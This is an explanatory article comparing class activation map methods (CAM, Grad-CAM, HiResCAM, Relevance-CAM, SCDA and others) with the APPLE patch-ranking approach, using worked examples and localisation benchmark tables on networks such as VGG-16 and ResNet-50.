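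Such a patch is not unusual, since a hit rate of 0.93 means that on average about one patch in 15 misses the object entirely. Each miss can push the outline outwards, which may increase coverage if the outline was too small. The outline is therefore likely to enclose more of the object when more patches miss it.

On coverage alone, random patches would beat almost any CAM heatmap with a sensible cut-off. If all 15 patches land at random inside the photograph, the smallest rectangle around them encloses the whole 112-pixel object about 98% of the time. That rectangle is typically about 200 pixels wide, so its IoU with the object is roughly 0.3.

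A fair comparison would give both methods the same area. On photographs where the object's outline is known, researchers could count the pixels that the patches cover, lower the CAM cut-off until its region has the same number, and compare how many of each region's pixels lie on the object. They could also compare the patch outline with a CAM region of the same size. Bounding boxes for such a test were available before APPLE, since Zhou and colleagues had used them to score CAM in 2015.

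## Does a class activation map still require changing the network?

CAM needs a network in which the last convolutional layer feeds GAP, and GAP feeds a single layer of class weights. Several widely used CNNs already end this way, and Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. Anyone with such a trained network can apply the CAM formula directly, so the map explains the network in use rather than an altered copy.

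The one precaution is to use the activations that enter GAP. In a ResNet, these are the values after the last skip connection. In a DenseNet, they are the values after a final rescaling step and a ReLU. With activations from one step earlier, the map's values would not add up to the class score.

VGG-16 and AlexNet still require changes before the original CAM can be used, because each has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. When Zhou and colleagues modified VGGnet for CAM, its top-1 accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

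A network with GAP doesn't need to be changed, and changing it mainly affects the map's detail. ResNet-50's last grid has only 7 × 7 positions, as GoogLeNet's did before Zhou and colleagues removed its final layers, so getting a finer map can be a reason to alter the network.

### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients of the class score in place of the missing class weights. A gradient here is the rate at which the score changes when one activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay the same. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the "bear" score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Software can calculate the gradients for a whole layer in one backward pass through the network.

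Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the *Z* positions of each channel to get the channel's weight:

*α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> ∂*S<sub>c</sub>* / ∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

It then combines the channels as CAM does and sets negative values to zero:

*L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = ReLU( Σ<sub>k</sub> *α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) )

On a network with GAP, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. The class score there is *S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*), so raising any activation in channel *k* by 1 changes the score by *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*/*Z*. Every gradient in the channel therefore has this value, and so does their average. This makes the sum inside the ReLU equal to the class activation map divided by *Z*. Selvaraju and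 colleagues leave out this constant, but it disappears anyway when software rescales the map for display.

In the earlier two-channel example, the "bear" weights are 0.25 and 0.125 under Grad-CAM, instead of 1 and 0.5. The Grad-CAM values are therefore a quarter of the CAM values: 1.25 at the top left and 0.375 in each bottom cell. Accordingly, Wizwand's *Weakly-supervised Localization on ILSVRC 2015 (val)*, an online list of benchmark results, gives both methods the same errors on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5.

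The ReLU can still change the box. In the "dog" map, the top-left cell was −2.5, so rescaling from the lowest value to the highest raised the empty top-right cell to 0.45. If ReLU first changes −2.5 to 0, the top-right cell stays at 0, and a cut-off of 0.2 keeps only the bottom row. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without the ReLU sometimes marked more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

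On VGG-16, the gradients depend on which later units are active for the photograph. A small enough change doesn't switch any unit on or off, and each max-pooling window still takes its value from the same position. Within that range, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. A large change, such as covering the bear's head, would switch some units on or off and so change the weights.

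This can go wrong when the score passes through a ReLU, as in the earlier example. The score there was *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>, with negative results set to zero, and the channel totals were 5 and 6. Small changes to these totals leave the score at 0, so every gradient is 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though removing channel 2 would raise the score to 5.

### Grad-CAM and CAM on VGG-16

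Selvaraju and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on a standard pretrained VGG-16 and compared it with the VGG network that Zhou and colleagues had altered. The table gives error rates on the ImageNet competition's validation images.

| Method | Localisation, top-1 | Localisation, top-5 | Classification, top-1 | Classification, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, original VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
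| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| CAM, altered VGG | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |

Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 localisation error than CAM and a slightly higher top-5 error. It also kept the original classification accuracy because it did not change the network.

Grad-CAM's top-1 lead over CAM comes from better classification, not better boxes. The original VGG-16 classified 69.6% of images correctly, and Grad-CAM got both the class and the box right for 43.5%, so about 62% of the correctly classified images had an acceptable box. The same calculation gives 64% for CAM. Changing the network may have improved the boxes a little, but the two teams also used different cut-offs, 15% of the map's maximum for Grad-CAM and 20% for CAM.

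Grad-CAM did less well on AlexNet. Wizwand lists a top-1 localisation error of 68.3%, higher than the 65.17% that Zhou and colleagues measured for backpropagation on the original AlexNet.

These results undercut the second advantage that Konam and colleagues claimed for ranked patches, that CAM requires changes to the network and APPLE does not. The claim was correct for the original CAM. But Grad-CAM appeared in 2016, before either APPLE publication, and drew class-specific heatmaps on the same unmodified VGG-16. By 2017, it was therefore the more relevant method to compare with APPLE.

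### The objection to averaging gradients

Averaging a channel's gradients is harmless when they are all equal, as they are with GAP. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so the gradients differ between positions. Draelos and Carin showed that averaging them can make the map mark positions that did not raise the class score.

Suppose a network has one channel with a 2 × 2 grid and a single fully connected layer. The activation is 4 at the top left and bottom right. The class weight is 1 at the top left, −0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.125, so both active cells get a value of 0.5, even though the top-left cell raised the score and the bottom-right cell lowered it.

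HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed instead, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the results over the channels:

*H<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> (∂*S<sub>c</sub>* / ∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)) *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

In the example, this gives 4 and −2, which add up to the score.

Draelos and Carin proved that a HiResCAM map exactly divides the class score, apart from the classifier's constant, under two conditions. The network must end in one fully connected layer, with or without GAP before it, and the map must come from the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 fails the first condition, so HiResCAM can still produce a map for it, but without this guarantee. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that offers such a guarantee for every network and layer, and they recommend choosing a network that meets the conditions for sensitive uses.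 The network's design therefore still matters for an exact class-specific map, but not for an approximate one.

They tested both methods on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 from which they had removed GAP, because with GAP the maps would have been identical. On 1,449 photographs, they measured the distance between each map and "the locations the model used". HiResCAM's distance was zero for all 20 classes because its own formula defined those locations, so this result follows from the proof and adds no evidence for it. Grad-CAM's nonzero distances do confirm that averaging changed the maps in practice.

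Grad-CAM's maps matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's. The mean IoU was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the marked area over more of the object. They showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet to paid online workers, who more often judged Grad-CAM's area to be larger for 16 of the 20 classes. For dogs, 71% of answers chose Grad-CAM and 14% chose HiResCAM. A map can therefore match an object's outline better because it explains the network less accurately.

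The same error could be serious in medicine. Draelos and Carin applied both methods to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a network that was basing its prediction on the right organ.

### Why Grad-CAM gets worse in earlier layers

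A map from an intermediate layer would have a much finer grid. VGG-16 has 56 × 56 positions at layer 7, compared with 14 × 14 in its last convolutional layer. The Grad-CAM formula works for any layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers distinguish less well between classes.

One cause is that Grad-CAM uses averaging to give each channel in layer 7 a single weight for all 3,136 positions. A channel that responds to dark spots may support "polar bear" at the bear's nose and count against it at a rock, but Grad-CAM applies the same weight at both.

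The max pooling after layer 7 makes the problem worse. Suppose a 2 × 2 block holds 5, 4, 0 and 0, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of the pooled value. The gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. If the channel had only this block, Grad-CAM would give the first two cells values of 1.25 and 1, even though pooling discards the 4.

The gradients also become less reliable. In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that gradients grow noisy and discontinuous as a network gets deeper. They compared Grad-CAM's channel weights at different depths of ResNet-50. In the last group of layers, a few channels had large weights and the rest had small ones. In the group before it, the weights were noisy and much more similar to each other, and even the highest-weighted channel in their example did not pick out the object, a fish.

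Lee and colleagues' other objection, which applies at any depth, is that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a channel, not how much the channel contributes. A channel with a large gradient and almost no activation contributes little to the score. It also adds little to Grad-CAM's map, because the map multiplies the weight by the activation, but Grad-CAM still ignores the activation's size when it sets the weight.

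### Weighting each position separately

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for drawing maps at several depths and merging them. Eshghi and colleagues describe LayerCAM as weighting each activation by its own gradient and using only the positive gradients. If two channels contribute 3 and −4 at one position, HiResCAM gives that position −1, while LayerCAM drops the −4 and gives it 3. LayerCAM can therefore mark more of an object, but its values no longer add up to the score. In the pooling example, it correctly gives the discarded activation a value of 0.

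Eshghi and colleagues report that LayerCAM with VGG-16 reached a mean IoU of 60.8% on the PASCAL VOC validation images and 61.4% on the test images. These figures are for weakly supervised segmentation, which usually uses the maps as starting points for training a second network, so they are not directly comparable with the IoU of a raw map, such as Grad-CAM's 31.8% above. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that LayerCAM's maps cover a wider area but in disconnected pieces, with several peaks in the same object. This would be a particular problem for the usual way of drawing boxes, which keeps only the largest connected piece.

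*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) also weights positions separately and combines maps from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. It rescales each map to between 0 and 1, enlarges the smaller maps to match the larger ones, and keeps the highest value at each position. The table gives their error rates on ImageNet, where both methods have a top-1 classification error of 31.87%.

| Method | Localisation, top-1 | Localisation, top-5 |
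|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 61.95% | 52.35% |
| Zoom-CAM | 59.11% | 48.64% |

Zoom-CAM did better in this comparison, but its 59.11% is worse than the 56.51% that Selvaraju and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. The two teams' Grad-CAM results differ by 5.4 points. They used different copies of the trained network, but the difference in classification error, about 1.5 points, is too small to explain that gap. The set-up evidently affected the results more than adding the intermediate layers did.

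Shi and colleagues also tested each layer alone and found that the last one located objects best. Most of the gain from combining layers came from adding the second-to-last. Rescaling may have limited the value of the earlier layers. It gives every map a maximum of 1, so a map that is mostly noise peaks as high as the last layer's, and taking the highest value across layers keeps those noisy peaks in the combined map.

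### Weighting channels by relevance

Relevance-CAM, the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps one weight per channel but replaces gradients with relevance, the share of the class score by which Achtibat and colleagues rank channels. A unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> ( *x<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>+</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>+</sup> ) *R<sub>j</sub>*

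Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of input *i*, *w<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is its weight to unit *j* with negative weights set to zero, and *R* is relevance. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and three inputs with activations of 2, 4 and 3 and weights of 1, 0.5 and −1. The positive contributions are 2, 2 and 0, so the inputs receive relevances of 3, 3 and 0.

This rule alone is not very sensitive to the class. Lee and colleagues therefore set the chosen class's starting relevance to its score and give the other classes negative relevance that adds up to the same amount. The relevance of channels that support many classes then tends to cancel out. Each channel's weight in the map is the sum of its relevance over all positions. Relevance-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass and no training.

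Lee and colleagues compared the maps with bounding boxes on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above each map's mean. The table shows mean IoU for ResNet-50's four groups of layers, from shallowest to deepest. It also includes Score-CAM, which uses each channel as a mask on the photograph and takes the resulting class score as the channel's weight.

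| Layers | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Group 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Group 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Group 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods were equally good in the last group. In the first group, Grad-CAM's IoU was almost two thirds lower, while Relevance-CAM's was only a little lower. The poor maps from ResNet-50's earlier layers were therefore largely due to Grad-CAM's weights.

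The results for VGG-16 were much less encouraging. Lee and colleagues kept the highest-valued half of the pixels, hid the rest, and measured the average percentage fall in the class probability, counting any rise as zero. A smaller fall is better. The third pooling layer comes directly after layers 5 to 7, which APPLE used in 2018.

| Method | Third pooling layer | Fifth pooling layer |
|---|---|---|
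| Grad-CAM | 85.43% | 23.15% |
| Score-CAM | 76.11% | 21.22% |
| Relevance-CAM | 72.25% | 22.42% |

Even with the best of these methods, the pixels chosen at the third pooling layer preserved little of the class probability. The finer map could explain part of the fall, since it may leave a photograph full of small holes, unlike anything in the training data. A random half of the pixels would have been a useful comparison. But Relevance-CAM's figure for the second group of ResNet-50 was only 39.02%, and Lee and colleagues conclude that VGG-16's intermediate layers are less able to extract class-specific features. If so, APPLE works in a part of VGG-16 where class-specific evidence is hard to isolate, whatever measure is used to rank the units.

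Lee and colleagues also argue that ResNet-50's shallow layers contain class-specific information. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the animals even in the first group of layers. Relevance only sets the weight of each channel, so the channels themselves must have responded to different places. But a channel that responds to stripes would be enough to separate the two animals. The link between stripes and the zebra class could still be in later layers, which set the channel's weight. In another photograph, the map from the first group marked a magpie together with the bar it was standing on, while maps from the last two groups marked only the bird.

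### Discarded activations

Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024) argued in *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow* that existing maps of intermediate layers are invalid. Later layers discard the activations of many intermediate units, for instance in max pooling, and Liao and colleagues wrote that no existing method removes these units.

The pooling example shows that this criticism is fair for Grad-CAM, but it is too broad for LayerCAM, which Liao and colleagues also name. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which already removes any activation that pooling discards, because the gradient there is exactly zero.

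Their method starts from the output of the last convolutional layer and reconstructs the earlier layers by running each operation in reverse. It handles pooling layers the way a deconvnet does, but at a convolutional layer it inverts the calculation instead of applying the transposed filters. It then multiplies the reconstructed values by gradient-based importance coefficients, which makes the map class-specific.

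Exact inversion is demanding because layer 6 of VGG-16 has 802,816 inputs and as many outputs, so the matrix that links them has about 640 billion entries, most of them zero. The reconstruction also starts from values that pooling and ReLU have changed, so a map of the results, despite its name, generally doesn't show the exact activations that the network computed for the photograph.

### Combining several layers

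Any method that merges maps from different depths needs a rule for choosing the layers. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar et al., 2021) uses the last layer before each pooling step, which in VGG-16 means layers 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13. It cites an experiment in which removing single layers from a residual network did serious damage only where the grid changed size. This is evidence that the network depends on these layers, but it doesn't show that their activations give the best explanation.

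Their method, SISE, works on an unmodified network:

1. Discard the channels whose average gradient for the class is zero or negative.
2. Stretch each remaining channel to the size of the image and use it as a mask.
3. Run the masked image through the network and weight the mask by the resulting confidence in the class.
4. Combine the masks into one map per layer.
5. Merge the maps from shallow to deep, and remove any area that the deeper map does not mark.

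The last step uses the deeper layers to set the location and the earlier ones to add detail, so noise from an early layer can't create a new marked area by itself. The method needs many extra runs, because the five VGG-16 layers have 1,472 channels in total and each channel kept after the first step needs its own run.

In *Combi-CAM*, Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026) use a simpler rule, adding up the Grad-CAM maps from every block of layers. They applied it to a network that estimates where a photograph was taken, built on a 32-block CNN called EfficientNet-B4. In an aerial view of Paris, the Eiffel Tower stood out only in the maps from block 22 onwards, and the last block's map covered a broader area. The network mistook a photograph of a replica tower in Madrid for one taken in Paris. Combi-CAM marked mainly the tower in that photograph, but for a replica in Las Vegas it also marked the surroundings.

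Such maps could help find the cause of a mistake, but Faget and colleagues judged a handful of photographs by eye and reported no scores. The fine detail is also expected, because the earlier blocks have finer grids.

The higher peaks in blocks 22 to 29 do not justify the paper's conclusion that these blocks contributed more to the decision than the last one. The blocks work mostly in sequence, so information from block 22 reaches the output through the later blocks, not separately from them. The peak also depends on how many positions and channels the signal is spread over. Adding the maps without scaling them still gives the blocks with the highest values the most influence on the result.

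### Comparisons between classes, and transformers

In their August 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues describe a general shift away from maps of one class score in one coarse layer. Combining layers is part of this shift.

Finer-CAM, one method in the review, compares classes by explaining the difference between two class scores, such as "polar bear" and "brown bear", so features that support both equally cancel out. In the two-channel example, the weights for "bear" minus "dog" are 1.5 and −0.5. The map has 7.5 at the top left and −1.5 in each bottom cell, which add up to 4.5, the difference between the scores.

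Comparing two classes also removes the ambiguity that Oh and Noh found in CAM. Adding 2 to both of channel 2's class weights moved the peak of the "bear" map without changing any probability, but the difference between those weights stayed at −0.5, so the comparative map did not change. The comparative map does depend on which class the user chooses for comparison.

The review also covers vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels to add up. They represent each square of the image as a list of numbers called a token, and attention weights determine how much information passes between tokens. These weights are easy to map, but Eshghi and colleagues caution that a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the final class. Some methods therefore trace relevance back through the whole trained transformer, including its skip connections.

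Other methods add a separate token for each class or train class-specific prompts, which are extra inputs to an existing transformer. These methods require changes to the network or further training, so the original trade-off partly applies again to the newer networks. Some CNN methods have the same drawback. F-CAM, for example, trains an additional decoder to produce a full-resolution map.

### What patch ranking requires

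APPLE leaves the network unchanged. Like Grad-CAM, it needs access to the activations. It also needs a choice of layers that suits both the network and the size of the objects, whereas Grad-CAM has a natural default, the last convolutional layer. APPLE as published also uses a deconvnet, which relies on max pooling to produce clear pictures and so suits VGG-16 better than networks that shrink their feature maps with strides.

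Naming the patches takes the most human work. Konam and colleagues used roughly 480 cropped pictures for the polar bear classifier alone. At that rate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 480,000 crops, although similar animals might share some. Modifying the network for CAM requires a lot of computation, but it reuses existing image labels.

| Method on VGG-16 | Preparation | Work for each photograph | Class-specific |
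|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | New final layers and further training | One forward pass | Yes |
| Grad-CAM, LayerCAM or Relevance-CAM | None | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
| SISE | None | One forward and one partial backward pass, plus up to 1,472 masked runs | Yes |
| APPLE without names | Choice of layers | One forward pass and 15 projections | No |
| APPLE with names | About 480 cropped pictures per kind of object | The same, plus 15 patch classifications | No |

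Ranking single positions by activation sum takes only one forward pass if the names and the deconvnet are left out. This could be useful where software can read activations but can't calculate gradients.

If gradients are available, a small change could make APPLE's ranking class-specific: scoring each position in layers 5 to 7 by its activation times the gradient of the class score, then showing the receptive fields of the highest-scoring positions. In a photograph of a bear and a dog, the two classes could then produce different patches. Molchanov and colleagues found that activation times gradient predicted the effect of removing a channel better than activation alone in all three layers, which gives some reason to expect a better ranking. However, they used the gradient of the loss and ranked whole channels, so the change to APPLE would need its own test.

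## What do measurements with boxes and masks show?

No published test appears to have compared APPLE's patches with boxes or outlines. The most similar method with such results is selective convolutional descriptor aggregation (SCDA), which also treats strong activations as a sign of the object and ignores the class. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2016) introduced SCDA to search for photographs of the same kind of bird, dog or car, and measured how well it located these objects within the images.

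### Adding up all the channels

SCDA runs a photograph through an unmodified VGG-16 and uses the 512 channels that come out of the last pooling layer:

1. At each position, add up the activations of all 512 channels.
2. Keep the positions whose total is above the mean.
3. Keep only the largest connected group of these positions.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle around the group.

In the two-channel example, the cell totals are 5, 0, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.75, so SCDA keeps every cell except the top right. SCDA amounts to CAM with a weight of 1 for every channel, so it marks the same region for "bear" and "dog". It needs no labels for the new photographs, although VGG-16 learned from labelled ones.

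APPLE ranks units in single channels, whereas SCDA adds the channels together because Wei and colleagues found single channels unreliable. When they overlaid randomly chosen channels on photographs, one channel responded to the tail of a pine warbler but to the head of a black-capped vireo. Another responded to a German shepherd's head but, in a photograph of a cockapoo, only to a piece of background. These are a few examples from the last layer, judged by eye, but they give reason to doubt that one strongly active unit marks the object. It is better evidence when many channels respond in the same place.

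The table gives the share of test photographs in which the box had an IoU above 0.5. The last column gives results for an older method that matches candidate boxes across photographs without a neural network.

| Photographs | SCDA | SCDA without step 3 | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.8% | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Dogs | 78.9% | 68.7% | 36.2% |
| Aircraft | 94.9% | 59.8% | 42.1% |
| Cars | 91.0% | 79.4% | 93.1% |

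Summed activations can therefore locate an object well without using the class. However, some photographs make the test easy. When the object's box fills more than half of the photograph, a box around the whole photograph passes, because its IoU equals the share that the object's box fills. The results for birds and aircraft are more informative because most of them fill less than half of the photograph.

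Step 3 matters most for aircraft, where omitting it lowers the score by 35 points. Without it, a few active positions on a cloud or grass can stretch the rectangle far beyond the aircraft. An outline around all of APPLE's patches has the same weakness, and APPLE has no equivalent of step 3.

Wei and colleagues also tried the twelfth convolutional layer. Its region followed a bird's shape more accurately but included many stray pieces of background, so they kept only the positions that the last layer also marked.

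### More than one object

SCDA assumes that a photograph has one main object. In one test photograph, its box covers two dogs. If two equally large dogs stand side by side, a box around both has an IoU of at most 0.5 with either one. If the dogs are separated by a gap, step 3 may drop one.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*, show the problem in a photograph from the "bicycle" class, where SCDA marked the bicycle, a person and a sign. Their successor method, deep descriptor transforming (DDT), compares several photographs that share one kind of object. Each position has a list of activations, *x*, with one number per channel. DDT collects these lists from all the photographs, calculates their mean, *x̄*, and finds the direction *ξ* along which they vary most (the first principal component). The score of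 a position is

*p* = *ξ*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − *x̄*)

DDT keeps the positions that score above zero and then draws a box as SCDA does. It assumes that bicycles recur throughout a set of bicycle photographs while the other things change.

| Photographs | SCDA | DDT |
|---|---|---|
| Object Discovery, one object each | 83.2% | 88.1% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 29.5% | 46.9% |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 34.5% | 49.4% |
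| Six classes absent from VGG's training | 37.8% | 69.1% |

SCDA did far worse on the PASCAL VOC photographs, many of which show several objects. DDT made up part of the difference, but not for every class. In VOC 2007, its boxes for people were correct 7.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for SCDA. DDT also requires someone to gather photographs of the same kind of object, which is similar to labelling them.

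*Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps* (Bency, Kwon and colleagues, 2016) uses the class score as another way to handle several objects. It cuts rectangles out of the last layer's grid, ranks them by the class score each produces, and follows several candidates at once.

### Why CAM often marks only part of an object

CAM can separate a bicycle from its rider, but it often marks too little of either, mostly because of how the network is trained. In the two-channel example, the network gives "bear" a probability of 98.9%, for a loss of 0.011 (the negative logarithm of the probability). If it also learned to respond to the bear's legs, raising the "bear" score by 1, the loss would fall by only 0.007. At a probability of 50%, the same change would reduce the loss by 0.38. Once the network can identify the animal from its head, training does little to strengthen the response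 to anything else.

Xue, Liu and colleagues add in *DANet* that training suppresses features that similar classes share. Much of a dog's body looks like a wolf's, so it does little to distinguish the two labels. They tested this by training a VGG network to name a bird's family and order as well as its species. Features that all warblers share help identify the family, even though they don't distinguish one warbler species from another. Localisation error fell from 55.9% to 50.7%, while classification worsened by about one point. A control network with similar extra outputs, but without the new method, did worse than ordinary CAM.

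A simpler remedy is to hide random parts of each training photograph, so that the network cannot always rely on the most telling part. In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018) divide each photograph into a grid, for example 16 squares of 56 × 56 pixels, and give each square a 50% chance of being covered every time the network trains on the photograph. When a dog's face is covered, the network has to identify the dog from other parts, such as its legs or tail. Singh and colleagues report that this raised localisation accuracy on ImageNet from 54.9% to 58.8%.

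### How a cut-off can imitate better coverage

Part of such a gain can come from the cut-off. Suppose a map gives a bear's head a value of 1, its body 0.15 and the snow 0.03. A cut-off of 0.2 keeps only the head. Taking the square root of every value changes them to 1, 0.39 and 0.17, so the same cut-off now keeps the whole bear but not the snow. The new map contains no new information, since a cut-off of 0.1 on the original map would have marked the same region.

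Choe and colleagues found something similar in practice. In a photograph of a duck, CAM's values peaked on the face, while Hide-and-Seek's spread over the body. The two maps gave about equally good boxes when each used its best cut-off. Some earlier papers had kept CAM's cut-off of 0.2, one had used 0.15, and another had searched over a range of values. Papers also differed in how they rescaled the maps. Comparing methods across a range of cut-offs, as *Region-CAM* does, removes some of this ambiguity.

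### Measures that don't depend on one cut-off

Choe and colleagues proposed two measures. The first requires outlines of the objects. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the method marks. Lowering the cut-off step by step through τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub> and so on gives a series of both, which pixel average precision (PxAP) combines:

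PxAP = Σ<sub>l</sub> precision(τ<sub>l</sub>) × (recall(τ<sub>l</sub>) − recall(τ<sub>l−1</sub>))

Suppose the bear in the two-channel example fills the two left-hand cells. The "bear" map has 5 at the top left, 0 at the top right and 1.5 in each bottom cell. A cut-off of 5 marks one cell, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A cut-off of 1.5 marks three cells, giving a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. PxAP is 1 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.83. Taking the square root of each value would not change PxAP, because the cells would stay in the same order.

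The second measure, MaxBoxAccV2, needs only boxes. For a given cut-off, it draws a box around every connected region and counts a photograph as correct if any of these boxes has a high enough IoU. It then uses the cut-off that gives the most correct photographs across the test set. Choe and colleagues calculate this for IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and average the three results. The result is higher than a user without the true boxes could expect, because those boxes determine both the best cut-off and the matching box.

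Both measures use the map for the correct class, so a network gains nothing from being a better classifier.

In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well Grad-CAM maps find an object separately from how well they cover it, using a ResNet-50 trained only on labels. The highest point of the map lay inside the true box for 96.6% of bird photographs, but MaxBoxAccV2 was only 58.4%. For dogs, the figures were 98.4% and 75.7%.

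Changing the formula for the map made little difference. On 500 of the bird photographs, Grad-CAM and three related methods all scored between 59.0% and 60.2% on the same network. Liang and colleagues then used the birds' boxes in training, so this part of their work is not weakly supervised. MaxBoxAccV2 rose to 71.5% when the convolutional layers could change, but only to 59.7% when they stayed fixed. This supports the view that partial coverage comes largely from what the convolutional layers learn.

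### What remained of the gains over CAM

Researchers had been using photographs with known boxes, sometimes including the test photographs, to choose a method's cut-off and other settings. Choe and colleagues made this practice explicit and gave every method the same photographs for tuning. They divided each collection into a large set with labels only, a small set with boxes or outlines for tuning, and a test set for the final result. The tuning sets have 10 photographs per class for ImageNet, about 5 for the birds, and 25 for a new collection of 100 classes drawn from OpenImages.

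They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each of three CNNs, with the same amount of training for all. The table gives the average over the three networks. ImageNet results are MaxBoxAccV2 scores, and the others are PxAP scores. The rows for later methods show the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
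| CAM | – | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Covers random squares of the photograph | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| ACoL | Erases the strongest region for a second classifier | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 |
| SPG | Uses confident regions of the map as training targets | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| ADL | Drops the strongest regions inside the network | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 |
| CutMix | Pastes pieces of photographs into one another | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

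Previous papers had reported that localization accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. With equal tuning, these gains almost disappeared. Some of the reported progress probably came from better classification, because the older measure also required the right label. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL improved classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average.

The averages hide some differences between methods. For example, Hide-and-Seek beat CAM by 3.5 points for birds on ResNet-50. Equal training may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. ADL's published accuracy for birds on a VGG network was 52.4%, but Choe and colleagues got only 39.2%, which they attribute to their shorter training.

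CAM clearly does better than a blob placed at the centre of every photograph, which scored 48.9 on ImageNet, 55.9 on the birds and 46.7 on OpenImages. But a simple network trained directly on the tuning photographs, with their boxes or outlines, scored 65.6, 85.0 and 66.4 on the same datasets. Someone with a few such photographs per class may therefore get better results by training on them than by using them to adjust CAM.

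### Results from 2025 and 2026

Eshghi and colleagues warn that papers on CAM-style methods measure localisation in incompatible ways. Recent results fall into at least two groups that should stay separate.

The first group uses Choe and colleagues' measures. Oh and Noh, whose extra classifier weights remove an ambiguity in CAM, tested three CNNs on ImageNet in 2025:

| Network | CAM, MaxBoxAccV2 | With the extra weights |
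|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 63.5% | 65.0% |

The scores in the CAM column are within 0.2 points of those Choe and colleagues had measured on the same kinds of network. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still uses this measure on bird photographs, with separate results for VGG-16 and a transformer.

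In the second group, a photograph counts as correct if the box for the known class has an IoU above 0.5. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) appears to report the highest recent figures. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The transformer stays unchanged, and only a small addition is trained to sort the squares of the image into foreground, background and ambiguous. The class must be identifiable from the foreground alone but not from the background.

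| Method | Type of network | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | CNN (VGG-16) | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| BAS (2024) | CNN (ResNet-50) | 95.4% | 72.0% |
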